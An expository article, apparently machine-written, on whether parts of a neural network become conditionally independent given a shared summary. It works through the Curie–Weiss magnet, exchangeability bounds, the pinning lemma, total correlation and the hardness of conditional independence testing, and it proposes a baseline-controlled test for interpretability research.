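# When the parts of a neural network become independent given a shared summary

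## What does it mean for parts of a network to be independent given a shared summary?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often the hyperbolic tangent or a function that turns negative values into zero. The result is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer taking its inputs from the one before, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. A training run is this whole procedure, from random start to finished weights. Two runs on the same examples usually end with different weights.

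Large networks contain billions of weights, so nobody can understand one by examining each weight. Gabrié (2019) concludes in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* that theory has to work with aggregated quantities, and that finding the relevant ones is the first open challenge. Physicists met the same difficulty with gases and magnets. They look for an order parameter, which is a collective quantity, such as an average over all the particles, that describes the state of the whole system. A mean-field theory treats each particle as responding to the average effect of all the others and ignores their individual influences.

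If such a description is accurate, the particles depend on one another almost entirely through the average, so someone who knows the average should learn almost nothing about one particle by inspecting another. Researchers have begun to ask whether neurons in trained networks, and larger groups of neurons, have the same property, which can be defined exactly.

### Independence and conditional independence

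Two random quantities $A$ and $B$ are independent if $P(a,b)=P(a)P(b)$ for all their values. Mutual information measures how far they are from that:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about $A$ from learning $B$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it is one bit for two fair coins that always land the same way. The correlation coefficient measures only linear dependence, so it can be zero even when two quantities depend strongly on each other.

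Two thermometers on the same balcony give readings $A$ and $B$ that rise and fall together over a year, so the readings are strongly dependent. But among the moments when the air is at one fixed temperature, such as exactly 12 degrees, only the instruments' errors vary, and those errors are unrelated. The readings are therefore conditionally independent given the temperature $S$, which means that $P(a,b\mid s)=P(a\mid s)\,P(b\mid s)$ for every value $s$ of $S$. Equivalently, the conditional mutual information $I(A;B\mid S)$, which is the mutual information between the readings at each value of $S$, averaged over those values, is zero.

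In this example, the temperature is the shared summary, the variable that the test holds fixed, and the thermometers are the parts. In a network, a part may be a single neuron, a group of neurons, an attention head (the component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text) or a circuit (a set of components that together carry out one function). The summary should have few dimensions, because one that recorded every detail of both thermometers would also make them independent, but without explaining anything.

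Philosophers say that the temperature screens off one reading from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* traces the term to Hans Reichenbach's account of how common causes produce correlations. Its supplement, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, explains that a variable can meet the screening-off conditions without being a common cause of anything. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, but among the cases with exactly one head, either toss determines the other. Both points come up in the simplest model of a magnet.

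### A magnet in which one number separates all the spins

The Curie–Weiss model consists of $N$ spins $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$. Each is either up ($+1$) or down ($-1$), and each attracts all the others equally. Hochstättler, Kirsch and Warzel (2014), in *Semicircle law for a matrix ensemble with dependent entries*, call it the easiest non-trivial model of magnetism. The probability of a configuration depends only on the sum $s=\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_N$:

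$$P(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2N}\,s^2\right)$$

The coupling $\beta$ is the strength of the attraction between spins. Physicists call it the inverse temperature because heat weakens the effect of the attraction. Configurations whose sum is large, whether positive or negative, are more probable, so the spins tend to line up. Multiplying out the square produces a term $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ for every pair of spins, so the probability doesn't split into one factor per spin.

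A substitution known as the Hubbard–Stratonovich identity makes it split. It is an ordinary Gaussian integral, which anyone can check by completing the square:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta s^2}{2N}\right)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}+x\,s\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{N}}\right)dx$$

On the left the sum appears squared, and the square is what couples the spins. On the right it appears only to the first power, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Write $h=x\sqrt{\beta/N}$ for the rescaled integration variable and treat it as a random quantity in its own right, the field. The joint probability of field and spins is then

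$$P(h,\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N)\;\propto\; e^{-Nh^2/2\beta}\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{h\sigma_i}$$

When $h$ is fixed, the joint distribution of the spins is a product with one factor per spin. Each spin points up with probability $e^{h}/(e^{h}+e^{-h})$ and has mean $\tanh h$, regardless of the other spins. This is exact for every $N$. Jalowy, Löwe and Terveer (2026) use the identity in this form in *The speed of convergence for propagation of chaos*, and Hochstättler and colleagues remark that physics textbooks contain the fact "in a somewhat hidden way".

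Given the spins, the field $h$ is Gaussian, with a mean of $\beta$ times the average spin and a variance of $\beta/N$. So $h$ is a rescaled copy of the average spin plus a little noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.04 for 1,000 spins at coupling 1.5. The field is a mathematical device, not an externally applied magnetic field, and one could generate it from the spins after their values are set. This makes it a good example of a variable that, once known, makes the parts independent of one another without having caused them.

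The trick uses the square root of $\beta$, so it works only when the spins attract one another. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019), a survey of such representations, states the result for this case. If identical parts are independent given some number, the covariance between any two equals the variance of the mean they share given that number, and a variance cannot be negative. Spins that repelled one another would have negative covariance, so no field of this kind could make them independent.

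It remains to find which values the field takes. Summing the joint formula over all the spins leaves a density for $h$ proportional to $\exp\!\big(-N\,[\,h^2/2\beta-\ln\cosh h\,]\big)$. With $N$ in the exponent, nearly all the probability sits where the bracket is smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives $h=\beta\tanh h$, or, with $m=\tanh h$ for the average spin,

$$m=\tanh(\beta m)$$

This is a self-consistency equation. An assumed average $m$ produces a field $\beta m$, each spin responds to that field with an average of $\tanh(\beta m)$, and that average must equal $m$. For couplings up to 1, the only solution is zero. At coupling 1.5, a first guess of 0.9 gives 0.874, then 0.865, then 0.861, and the sequence settles at about 0.859. By symmetry, $-0.859$ is also a solution. The average spin, or magnetisation, is the model's order parameter (Jalowy, Kabluchko and colleagues, 2023,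 *When does the chaos in the Curie-Weiss model stop to propagate?*). At coupling 1.5, a magnet of 1,000 spins typically has about 929 up and 71 down, or the reverse, with equal probability.

### What different summaries leave over

For the same magnet at coupling 1.5, the table shows how much the covariance between any two spins depends on the choice of summary. The last row assumes the sum is at its typical value.

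| What the observer knows | Covariance of two spins | With 1,000 spins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The sign of the magnetisation | about $+0.17/N$ | $+0.00017$ |
| The field $h$ | exactly 0 | 0 |
| The exact sum of the spins | about $-0.26/N$ | $-0.00026$ |

If we know nothing about the magnet, each spin is equally likely to be up or down. Hochstättler and colleagues prove that the average product of two spins tends to $m^2$, which here is $0.859^2$, or about 0.74. One spin therefore carries about 0.44 bits of information about any other, out of a possible one bit. Nearly all of that information is about which way the magnet as a whole is pointing.

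Once the observer knows the sign, that news is worth nothing and a small remainder shows itself. Jalowy, Kabluchko and colleagues give the variance of the magnetisation within one sign, multiplied by $N$, as

$$v^2=\frac{1-m^2}{1-\beta(1-m^2)}$$

which comes to about 0.434 at coupling 1.5. Independent spins with the same average would give $1-m^2$, about 0.263. The excess of 0.171 has to come from the covariances, and sharing it out among a spin's $N-1$ partners gives each pair about $0.17/N$. For 1,000 spins the mutual information between two of them is then some three ten-millionths of a bit. The cause of the remainder is that the field still wobbles slightly around its typical value, and all the spins follow it.

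Fixing the exact sum overcorrects and makes the spins slightly negatively correlated. If exactly 929 of 1,000 spins are up, and the first one is up, only 928 of the other 999 can be. This is like drawing balls from an urn without replacement, and it leaves a covariance of $-(1-m^2)/(N-1)$ between every pair. The coin-toss example has the same problem on a smaller scale. The field is only a noisy copy of the sum, yet it separates the spins slightly better, so a more detailed summary isn't always a better one.

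For two spins in a large magnet these remainders hardly matter, and physicists would say that the spins are independent to leading order given any of the three summaries. How much the spins depend on each other without a summary varies greatly with the coupling. *Local Semicircle Law for Curie-Weiss Type Ensembles* (Fleermann, Kirsch and Kriecherbauer, 2019) lists how the correlation of two spins behaves without conditioning. It is zero at coupling 0, shrinks like $1/N$ between 0 and 1, shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$ at 1, and does not shrink above 1. At coupling 0.5 the correlation is about $1/N$, so a test on two spins would detect almost no dependence with or without conditioning. Conditioning on the summary makes a noticeable difference only when the system as a whole can be in more than one state.

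Small remainders can also add up. A magnet of 1,000 spins has about half a million pairs, all with a covariance of the same sign. Jalowy, Kabluchko and colleagues examined how large a group of spins can be before the dependence shows. They compared the distribution of the number of up spins in the group with what independent spins would give, allowing for the two possible signs of the magnetization. The difference tends to zero if the group is a vanishing fraction of the magnet, but not if it is a fixed fraction. For the whole magnet at coupling 1.5, their formula gives a total variation distance of about 0.12, which means the two distributions assign some event probabilities about 12 percentage points apart. So the claim that the parts are independent given the summary may be true of any handful of parts but false of all of them together.

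Magnets of this kind resemble neural networks. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, review a related model with random couplings, in which a spin represents a neuron's activity and a coupling represents the connection between two neurons. The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, stores patterns in such couplings. *Propagation of chaos in the Random field Curie-Weiss model* (2023), which is chiefly about magnets with random local fields, reports that the Hopfield network's units also become independent when the stored patterns are few and the network's overlap with one of them, its degree of agreement with that pattern, is known. Here the summary is the overlap, which identifies the memory that the network is recalling.

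### Three claims about a network that are easy to confuse

The spins in the magnet fluctuate, so they are clearly what is random. In a trained network, we have to choose what to treat as random, and "the neurons are independent" can mean at least three different things depending on that choice.

For independence across training runs, the weights are the random quantities. We train the same architecture many times from different random starts and ask whether one neuron's weights carry information about another's.

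Independence across inputs is a property of a single trained network. The weights are fixed, and the activations are random because the inputs vary. Two neurons are independent if knowing the activation of one doesn't help predict the activation of the other.

Causal independence is about interventions. An experimenter overwrites the activation of one neuron while the network is running and checks whether the other changes.

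Three toy networks with two neurons each show that these are not equivalent. Let the inputs $x$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ be separate fair coin tosses with values $+1$ and $-1$, let the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ also be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the activations.

In the *same-input network*, $a_1=w_1x$ and $a_2=w_2x$. Each run sets the two weights by separate coin tosses, so the weights are independent across runs. The neurons aren't connected to each other, so overwriting one doesn't change the other. But in every finished network, the activations are either always equal or always opposite, because both neurons receive the same input.

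In the *matched-sign network*, $a_1=w_1x_1$ and $a_2=w_2x_2$, and the network is trained to make $a_1a_2$ equal $x_1x_2$. This requires the weights to have the same sign, so half the runs end with both at $+1$ and half with both at $-1$. Across runs, one weight determines the other. Within any one network, the activations are independent because they depend on separate coin tosses, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and again no connection runs between the two units.

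The *wired network* has $a_1=w_1x_1$ and $a_2=w_2x_2a_1$, and its weights again come from separate tosses. The weights are independent across runs, and the activations are independent across inputs because the toss $x_2$ makes $a_2$ equally likely to take either value, whatever $a_1$ is. But flipping $a_1$ while holding $w_2$ and $x_2$ fixed always flips $a_2$.

| Toy network | Independent across runs? | Independent across inputs? | Causally independent? |
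|---|---|---|---|
| Same-input | yes | no | yes |
| Matched-sign | no | yes | yes |
| Wired | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three claims fails in some network where the other two hold, so no claim follows from the other two. The appropriate summary also differs. For independence across runs, it is a collective property of the finished network, such as the shared sign of the two weights in the matched-sign network, which corresponds to the sign of the magnetisation. For independence across inputs, the summary must vary with the input, as $x$ does in the same-input network. Conditioning on a summary cannot remove the wire in the third network, because conditioning changes what an observer knows, not the network.

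Most of the established theory is about runs. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) starts from the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. The neurons are highly correlated in this distribution, so the paper replaces it with a product of separate distributions, one per neuron, where each neuron interacts only with the average behaviour of the rest. Propagation of chaos justifies such a step at large width. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe it as the tendency of neurons that interact through a mean field to become independent as the width grows. For networks trained by gradient descent with added noise, they quote a bound on the gap between the joint distribution of $N$ neurons and that of $N$ independent draws. The gap per neuron is at most of order $1/N$, plus a term that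 decays as training proceeds.

A gap of order $1/N$ can add up to a total across all $N$ neurons that does not shrink as $N$ grows. The magnet is similar, in that a few spins look independent but the whole does not. For many purposes this is harmless. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents the ability to describe the population of neurons as a whole, while ignoring individual neurons, as the main attraction of the infinite-width limit.

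Independence across runs, however, does little to help explain one particular network. The same-input network meets the across-runs condition perfectly, yet its two activations are as dependent as possible. Studying a trained network part by part requires independence across inputs, causal independence, or both, and each needs separate evidence.

### Where the question comes from

The question in this form comes from Vaintrob and Greenspan's *Mean field sequence* (2026), a series of online posts that they began at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation formerly called PIBBSS. They want to use mean-field theory for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks and why a network produces a given output. They start by separating a large, stable background from a small foreground system that reacts to it. For example, a neighbourhood bakery depends on the economy,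 but its closing would barely affect the economy. The economy consists of bakeries and other small businesses, so the same objects appear in both the background and the foreground.

This picture becomes a theory under two assumptions. The background statistically determines the behaviour of each small component, and the components together make up the background. Combining the two gives a self-consistency equation such as $m=\tanh(\beta m)$. Vaintrob and Greenspan consider the first assumption more problematic. A footnote states it rigorously as the requirement that the components be conditionally independent given the background, up to corrections that are negligible at leading order. In a neural network, each component is a neuron's activation as a function of the input, and the background is what all the neurons produce together. In the comments under *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob accepts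 the physicists' term "cavity method" for this way of treating one component separately from the rest.

They do not expect the assumption to hold everywhere. Their standard example of failure is the two-dimensional Ising model, a magnet in which each spin interacts only with its neighbours on a grid. Adjacent spins influence each other directly, so they remain dependent even when the overall magnetisation is known. In other cases, the chosen summary is too coarse. The sun's total mass, temperature and electromagnetic field are not enough to predict what a small piece of solar matter will do, but a summary with many more components, describing the sun in chunks a few metres across, works very well. Each chunk is still vastly larger than an atom. A failed test on a network could therefore mean that the neurons depend on one another directly, like neighbouring spins, or that the experimenter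 held the wrong thing fixed.

The same definition applies to parts larger than a neuron. A network might contain modules, which are groups of neurons or weights that depend strongly on one another and only weakly on the rest. These modules could be independent of each other given a summary even if the neurons inside each one are not. A "natural latent" is a summary that makes the parts independent and can also be recovered from each part alone. The magnet comes fairly close to meeting the second requirement, since at coupling 1.5 the sign of the whole can be inferred correctly from a single spin about 93% of the time.

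## How much of this independence comes for free, and what would be a fair test?

Weak versions of the claim are true of almost any system, trained or not. An experiment on a network can easily rediscover one of them, so it helps to know beforehand how much independence they imply.

### Summaries that cannot fail

Each neuron in a layer computes a fixed function of the previous layer's activations. Given those activations, the neuron's own activation has no remaining uncertainty, so it is independent of every other variable. The conditional mutual information between any two neurons in a layer, given the layer's full input, is therefore exactly zero, even in a network with random weights. This summary has as many dimensions as the previous layer has neurons, often thousands, and conditioning on it does not explain why the neurons are related.

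Even a summary with few dimensions can make neurons independent trivially. Suppose a network classifies points in a plane. The two input coordinates determine every activation in every layer, so all the neurons are independent given those coordinates, whatever the network has learned. The size of a summary is therefore informative only relative to the number of dimensions along which the input varies.

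If the summary instead leaves part of the input undetermined, all the remaining variation in the layer comes from that part. Two neurons are then independent only if they respond to unrelated aspects of it, as the two units of the matched-sign network respond to separate coin tosses. If the input varies along $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ neurons can vary continuously and be exactly independent across inputs. This is because the activations of the whole layer lie on a surface of at most $d$ dimensions, while $N$ independent quantities that vary continuously would fill a volume of $N$ dimensions. In a layer much wider than its input, the neurons can therefore be at best approximately independent, or independent within small groups.

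### Neurons as balls in an urn

A version of independence across training runs also follows from symmetry alone. Swapping two neurons in a fully connected hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. If every neuron's starting weights come from the same distribution and the training procedure treats all neurons alike, training is exactly as likely to produce the swapped network as the original. Statisticians call such random quantities exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

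In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones always behaves as if someone had picked a coin with a random bias $p$ and then tossed it over and over:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{n}p^{x_i}(1-p)^{1-x_i}\,d\mu(p)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the bias $p$. Given $p$, the terms are independent, so every such sequence has a shared summary. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) traces the later work. Hewitt and Savage extended the theorem to quantities with more than two values, replacing $p$ with a whole probability distribution. The exact statement can fail for finite sequences. For example, two units that always take opposite values are exchangeable, but they can't be a mixture of coin tosses. Ruling out two ones would require $p^2$ to average zero, and ruling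 out two zeros would require $(1-p)^2$ to average zero, so the bias would have to be both 0 and 1.

A layer is finite, so what matters is how badly the theorem fails for $N$ neurons. Diaconis and Freedman worked this out in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Let $P_k$ be the joint distribution of any $k$ of the neurons and $M_k$ the closest mixture of independent draws. Then

$$\|P_k-M_k\|\;\le\;\frac{k(k-1)}{N}$$

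where the distance on the left is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event.

Suppose we write each neuron's weights on a ball and put the $N$ balls in an urn. The contents of the urn, with no record of which ball belongs to which neuron, are the layer's empirical distribution. Given those contents, exchangeability makes every assignment of balls to neurons equally likely, so inspecting $k$ neurons amounts to drawing $k$ balls without replacement. Independent draws would be made with replacement, and the two procedures differ only if some ball comes up twice. With replacement, each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of draws has probability $1/N$ of being the same ball, so the probability of any event differs between the two procedures by at most $k(k-1)/2N$.

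In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the bound is 0.1 percentage points for two neurons, 4.5 points for ten and about 50 points for 32. For 46 or more neurons, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. If each unit can take only $c$ different values, Diaconis and Freedman have a second bound, $2ck/N$, which is better for large groups. They also give examples showing that neither rate can be improved. For the whole layer, Gavalakis and colleagues bound the relative entropy, which measures the difference between two distributions in bits. With 1,000 neurons, their bound is about 1,436 bits, or 1.4 bits per neuron.

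Any few neurons are therefore nearly independent across runs given the layer's empirical distribution, and we can know this without training a network. The same theorem covers the heights of 1,000 people listed in random order. The problem is again the size of the summary. If each of the 1,000 neurons has 100 weights, the empirical distribution contains 100,000 numbers and leaves out only the order of the neurons, which is worth about 8.5 bits per neuron. The magnet's summary was smaller because a spin has just two values, so the distribution reduces to one number, the fraction of spins that are up. For neurons with many continuous weights, someone has to show that the distribution is nearly the same in every run or varies along only a few dimensions. The theorem also doesn't apply to the activations of one trained network across inputs, because those neurons are no longer interchangeable.

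Exchangeability isn't necessary if the experimenter can choose which units to look at. Trotter and Winkler proved that every sufficiently long sequence of random variables with $m$ possible values contains $k$ variables whose joint distribution is as close as we like to a mixture of independent, identical draws, regardless of how the variables in the sequence depend on one another. So anyone who searches a very large network for a few neurons that fit this pattern should expect to find some.

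### What a hundred pinned units can do

Pinning a unit means learning its value and conditioning on it. Suppose we have more than 100 binary units, with any joint distribution, and pin randomly chosen ones one at a time. At some point before the hundredth pin, the average mutual information between two of the remaining units, given the pinned ones, is at most 0.01 bits. This is a case of the pinning lemma, which has a short proof.

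The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, which for a binary unit is at most 1. The conditional entropy $H(X\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after learning $Z$. In these terms, the conditional mutual information is

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

Put the units in random order and call them $X_1,X_2,\dots$ Now watch the unit $X_{101}$ while pinning the hundred before it one at a time. Let $h_t$ be the uncertainty about $X_{101}$ after $t$ pins, averaged over all random orders. The next pin lowers it by

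$$h_t-h_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,I(X_{101};X_{t+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_t)\,\big]$$

Because the order is random, $X_{101}$ and $X_{t+1}$ are two random units among those not yet pinned, so the right-hand side is the average pairwise dependence after $t$ pins. Adding up the hundred equations for $t=0,\dots,99$ leaves $h_0-h_{100}$ on the left, which is at most 1 bit because the uncertainty starts at 1 bit or less and can't fall below zero. The hundred averages therefore sum to at most 1 bit, so at least one of them is at most 0.01 bits.

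Raghavendra and Tan (2011), in *Approximating CSPs with Global Cardinality Constraints Using SDP Hierarchies*, use this argument to design algorithms for problems such as dividing a network's points into two equal groups. Montanari (2007), in *Estimating Random Variables from Random Sparse Observations*, proved a closely related result for decoding and group testing. In that result, each variable is revealed with some small probability. *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) credits both and adapts the lemma to drawing many random variables at once.

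The proof doesn't depend on the total number of units, so a hundred pins are enough for a thousand units or a billion. With $q$ possible values per unit, the starting uncertainty is at most $\log_2 q$ bits, so activations rounded to 256 levels need 800 pins to reach the same 0.01 bits. The lemma doesn't show when to stop adding pins, and conditioning on extra ones can make the other units more dependent.

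A hundred pinned units are a poor explanation because they are chosen arbitrarily and can together take $2^{100}$ combinations of values. They are still a useful baseline, since a proposed summary captures no structure if it leaves as much dependence as pinning the same number of random neurons.

For some systems, no set of pins does much better than the lemma guarantees. The lemma brings the average absolute covariance of two units down to $\epsilon$ with a number of pins of order $1/\epsilon^2$, and Allen, O'Donnell and Zhou had conjectured that order $1/\epsilon$ would be enough. *Mean-field approximation, convex hierarchies, and the optimality of correlation rounding* (Jain, Koehler and Risteski, 2018) disproved the conjecture using the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, a magnet in which every pair of spins attracts or repels at random. Pinning any $t$ of its spins leaves an average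 absolute covariance of at least a constant divided by $\sqrt{t}$, so reaching $\epsilon$ takes at least order $1/\epsilon^2$ pins.

### Why nearly independent pairs are not enough

A remainder of 0.01 bits allows a covariance of about 0.12 between two units with values $+1$ and $-1$. Suppose 900 units remain after pinning, each equally likely to be up or down, and every pair has that covariance. The variance of their sum is then about 96,000, compared with 900 if the units were independent. The standard deviation is therefore about ten times as large as it would be under independence, even though a test on any one pair would detect almost no dependence.

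Units in a layer can be exactly pairwise independent even when the layer has very few degrees of freedom. Suppose ten fair coins each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and the layer has one unit for every non-empty subset of the coins, with an activation equal to the product of the coins in that subset. Any two of the 1,023 units are independent without conditioning on a summary, although the ten coins determine all of them.

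Two quantities capture this kind of collective dependence. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, develops the theory of both:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\sum_i H(X_i)-H(X_1,\dots,X_N)$$

$$\mathrm{DTC}=H(X_1,\dots,X_N)-\sum_i H(X_i\mid\text{all the others})$$

The total correlation, TC, is the number of bits saved by describing the units together instead of one at a time. The dual total correlation, DTC, is the uncertainty about all the units together minus the sum of the uncertainty left about each unit once the others are known. Both are zero only when all the units are jointly independent, and for two units both equal the mutual information. In the layer built from ten coins, TC is 1,013 bits and DTC is 10 bits. DTC is small because a ten-bit summary, the coins themselves, determines every unit.

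Montanari extends the result from pairs to larger groups. After a small random fraction of the variables is revealed, any fixed number $k$ of randomly chosen variables are jointly close to independent, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. But for binary variables the constant in that error grows like $3^k$, so the guarantee is useful only for a few variables at a time.

### Splitting a distribution into products

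Stronger theorems describe all the units at once, but they need assumptions. Under those assumptions, a complicated distribution is close to a mixture of product distributions, where all the units are independent within each one. The shared summary is then a label for which of these distributions the units were drawn from.

Eldan and Gross (2017), in *Decomposition of mean-field Gibbs distributions into product measures*, treat binary units whose configurations $x$ have probability proportional to $e^{f(x)}$. The magnet has this form. For each configuration, they compute the field on every unit, which is half the change in $f$ when that unit flips from down to up, and collect these fields into a vector. Their main condition is that the vectors across all configurations point in relatively few directions. They measure this by drawing a vector of $N$ independent Gaussian numbers, finding the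 field vector that has the largest inner product with it, and averaging that inner product over many draws. If the fields are of bounded size, the average $D$ is of order $\sqrt{N}$ when every configuration produces much the same fields, and of order $N$ when the fields can take any pattern of signs. The theorem requires $D$ to be small compared with $N$, along with limits on the field on each unit and on how much the fields change when one unit flips.

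Under these conditions the distribution is close to a mixture of products, and nearly all the members of the mixture have averages $m$ that almost solve

$$m_i=\tanh\big(\partial_i f(m)\big)$$

where $\partial_i f$ is the field on unit $i$. This is the self-consistency equation of the magnet, with a separate average for each unit.

For pairwise couplings, the condition is that the sum of the squared couplings must be small compared with $N$, which is easy to check. The Curie–Weiss magnet meets this condition because it has about $N^2$ couplings of size $1/N$, whose squares add up to a constant. A grid of spins does not, because each spin has four neighbours at a fixed strength and the sum therefore grows in proportion to $N$. The spin glass for which pinning fails does not meet it either, because its couplings have size about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

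The theorem concerns the limit of very large systems, so it offers no assurance about a layer of a thousand neurons. For the Curie–Weiss magnet, Eldan and Gross bound the total error in the self-consistency equation by $5001(1+\beta)^2N^{7/8}$. That error can never exceed $2N$, so the bound rules out nothing when there are fewer than about $10^{27}$ spins. The direct calculation for that magnet gives a much sharper result.

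Austin assumes only a bound on the dual total correlation (DTC). If the DTC of $N$ units is at most $\delta^3N$, their distribution is a mixture in which the label carries no more information than the DTC, and the members are on average within $2\delta$ of a product distribution. The distance is the average fraction of units one must change to turn a sample from one distribution into a sample from the other. The proof builds the mixture by pinning a small set of units. Conversely, any mixture of $k$ product distributions has a DTC of at most $\log k$, so having a small DTC is nearly equivalent to being a simple mixture of product distributions. For 1,000 units and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem requires a DTC of at most 1 in natural-logarithm units, about 1.4 bits, and even then up to a fifth of the units, on average, might have to change to match a product distribution.

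The result holds for units with any range of values, so it would cover the weight vectors of neurons in a posterior, but someone would first have to bound that posterior's DTC. *The structure of low-complexity Gibbs measures on product spaces* (2018) shows one way to avoid needing such a bound. It extends the condition on fields beyond two-valued units and divides the space of configurations into pieces on which the distribution is mostly close to a product.

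### What a substantive claim has to add

A claim about trained networks is interesting to the extent that these free results don't already imply it. The summary must have far fewer dimensions than the input, and fewer than the number of random neurons that would work equally well as a summary. The independence must also be joint, because the ten-coin layer passes every pairwise test.

The same method of computing the summary also has to work in every run. Otherwise an experimenter could fit a new summary to each network and would learn nothing general about training. Pinned units can't meet this requirement, since neuron 17 in one network has no counterpart in the next. An order parameter such as average spin can meet it, because the formula is the same for every magnet even though the value may differ.

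### A test, step by step

A test that takes the free versions into account could go as follows.

1. Choose the parts before measuring any dependence between them. For single neurons, take a random sample. For groups of neurons, settle the partition on one set of data and run the test on another. Otherwise Trotter and Winkler's theorem, or ordinary luck, can supply the result.

2. Decide whether to test across runs or across inputs. Across runs, each finished network counts as one observation; across inputs, each fresh input does. Causal independence needs a separate experiment.

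3. Fit a summary $S$ with a stated number of dimensions on part of the data. Compute it from one random half of the neurons and test the other half. A summary computed from the very units under test can make them slightly dependent, as fixing the exact sum of the spins does in the magnet.

4. On held-out data, train two predictors for each part $A_i$. Give one of them only $S$, and the other $S$ and all the remaining parts. The improvement of the second over the first, in bits, estimates $I(A_i;A_{\text{rest}}\mid S)$. Adding the definitions of TC and DTC shows what the improvements sum to:

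$$\sum_i I(A_i;A_{\text{rest}}\mid S)=\mathrm{TC}(A\mid S)+\mathrm{DTC}(A\mid S)$$

The sum is zero only if the parts are jointly independent given $S$. In the ten-coin layer with no summary, every unit adds one bit to the sum.

5. Run the same procedure on the baselines below, with the same amount of data.

6. Apply the recipe for $S$ unchanged to networks from new training runs.

| Baseline | What it rules out |
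|---|---|
| No summary at all | The parts were hardly dependent to begin with |
| Random groups of the same sizes | Any partition would have done as well |
| The same architecture, untrained | The independence comes from the architecture or the data |
| As many random pinned neurons as $S$ has dimensions | The pinning lemma accounts for the result |

The first baseline matters because a weakly coupled magnet passes a pairwise test with any summary, or with none. A convincing result would show strong dependence before conditioning on the summary and little afterwards, with clearly less remaining than after conditioning on the pinned neurons. Independence across runs can also be tested by replacing a layer's neurons with fresh draws from a fitted distribution, as the rainbow experiments do, and checking whether the network still performs well.

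The estimate in step 4 can err in either direction. If the predictor given all the parts is too weak, it misses real dependence. If the predictor given only $S$ is too weak, adding the other parts improves the prediction just by supplying information about $S$ that the predictor failed to use, so the parts look dependent when they aren't. Better predictors reduce both errors, but a theorem in statistics shows that every procedure must make some assumptions.

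### Why no test of conditional independence works in all cases

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) shows a limit on tests of whether two parts $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous summary $Z$. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time when the parts are dependent given $Z$, whatever the form of the dependence. Such a test detects dependence no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. This holds for every sample size $n$, even if all the variables are bounded.

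Ordinary independence is much easier to test than conditional independence. One can shuffle the values of $Y$ among the samples, which destroys any connection with $X$, and compare the real data with the shuffled data. To test conditional independence this way, one would have to shuffle among samples with the same $Z$, but no two samples agree exactly when $Z$ is continuous. The later decimal places of $Z$ could also encode the value of $X$. Then $Z$ would determine $X$, so $X$ and $Y$ would be conditionally independent given $Z$, and a finite sample can't rule out every such code. Shah and Peters add that some conditionally dependent distributions lie a definite distance away from every conditionally independent one, so the difficulty isn't simply that the two kinds of distribution can be arbitrarily close.

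The difficulty goes away when the summary takes only a few values, such as the sign of a magnetisation or the class of an image, because one can test ordinary independence separately within each value. For continuous summaries, *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists assumptions that make a test possible, for example that the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known, is well estimated, or changes smoothly with $Z$. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for many network summaries, but it isn't guaranteed.

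Shah and Peters' practical remedy is to predict $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$ with any regression method, multiply the two prediction errors for each sample, and check whether the average product differs from zero. The test is reliable if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. It detects only the remaining covariance, so it would miss subtler dependence.

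Testing for any dependence at all between the prediction errors would be a mistake, as one of their examples shows. Let $X=ZN_X$ and $Y=ZN_Y$, with $Z$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ all independent. Then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. But a large $Z$ tends to make both errors large, so a sensitive test would find dependence between the errors and wrongly conclude that $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$. A summary that scales all the activations in a layer up or down would produce the same pattern.

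### A precedent from recordings of the brain

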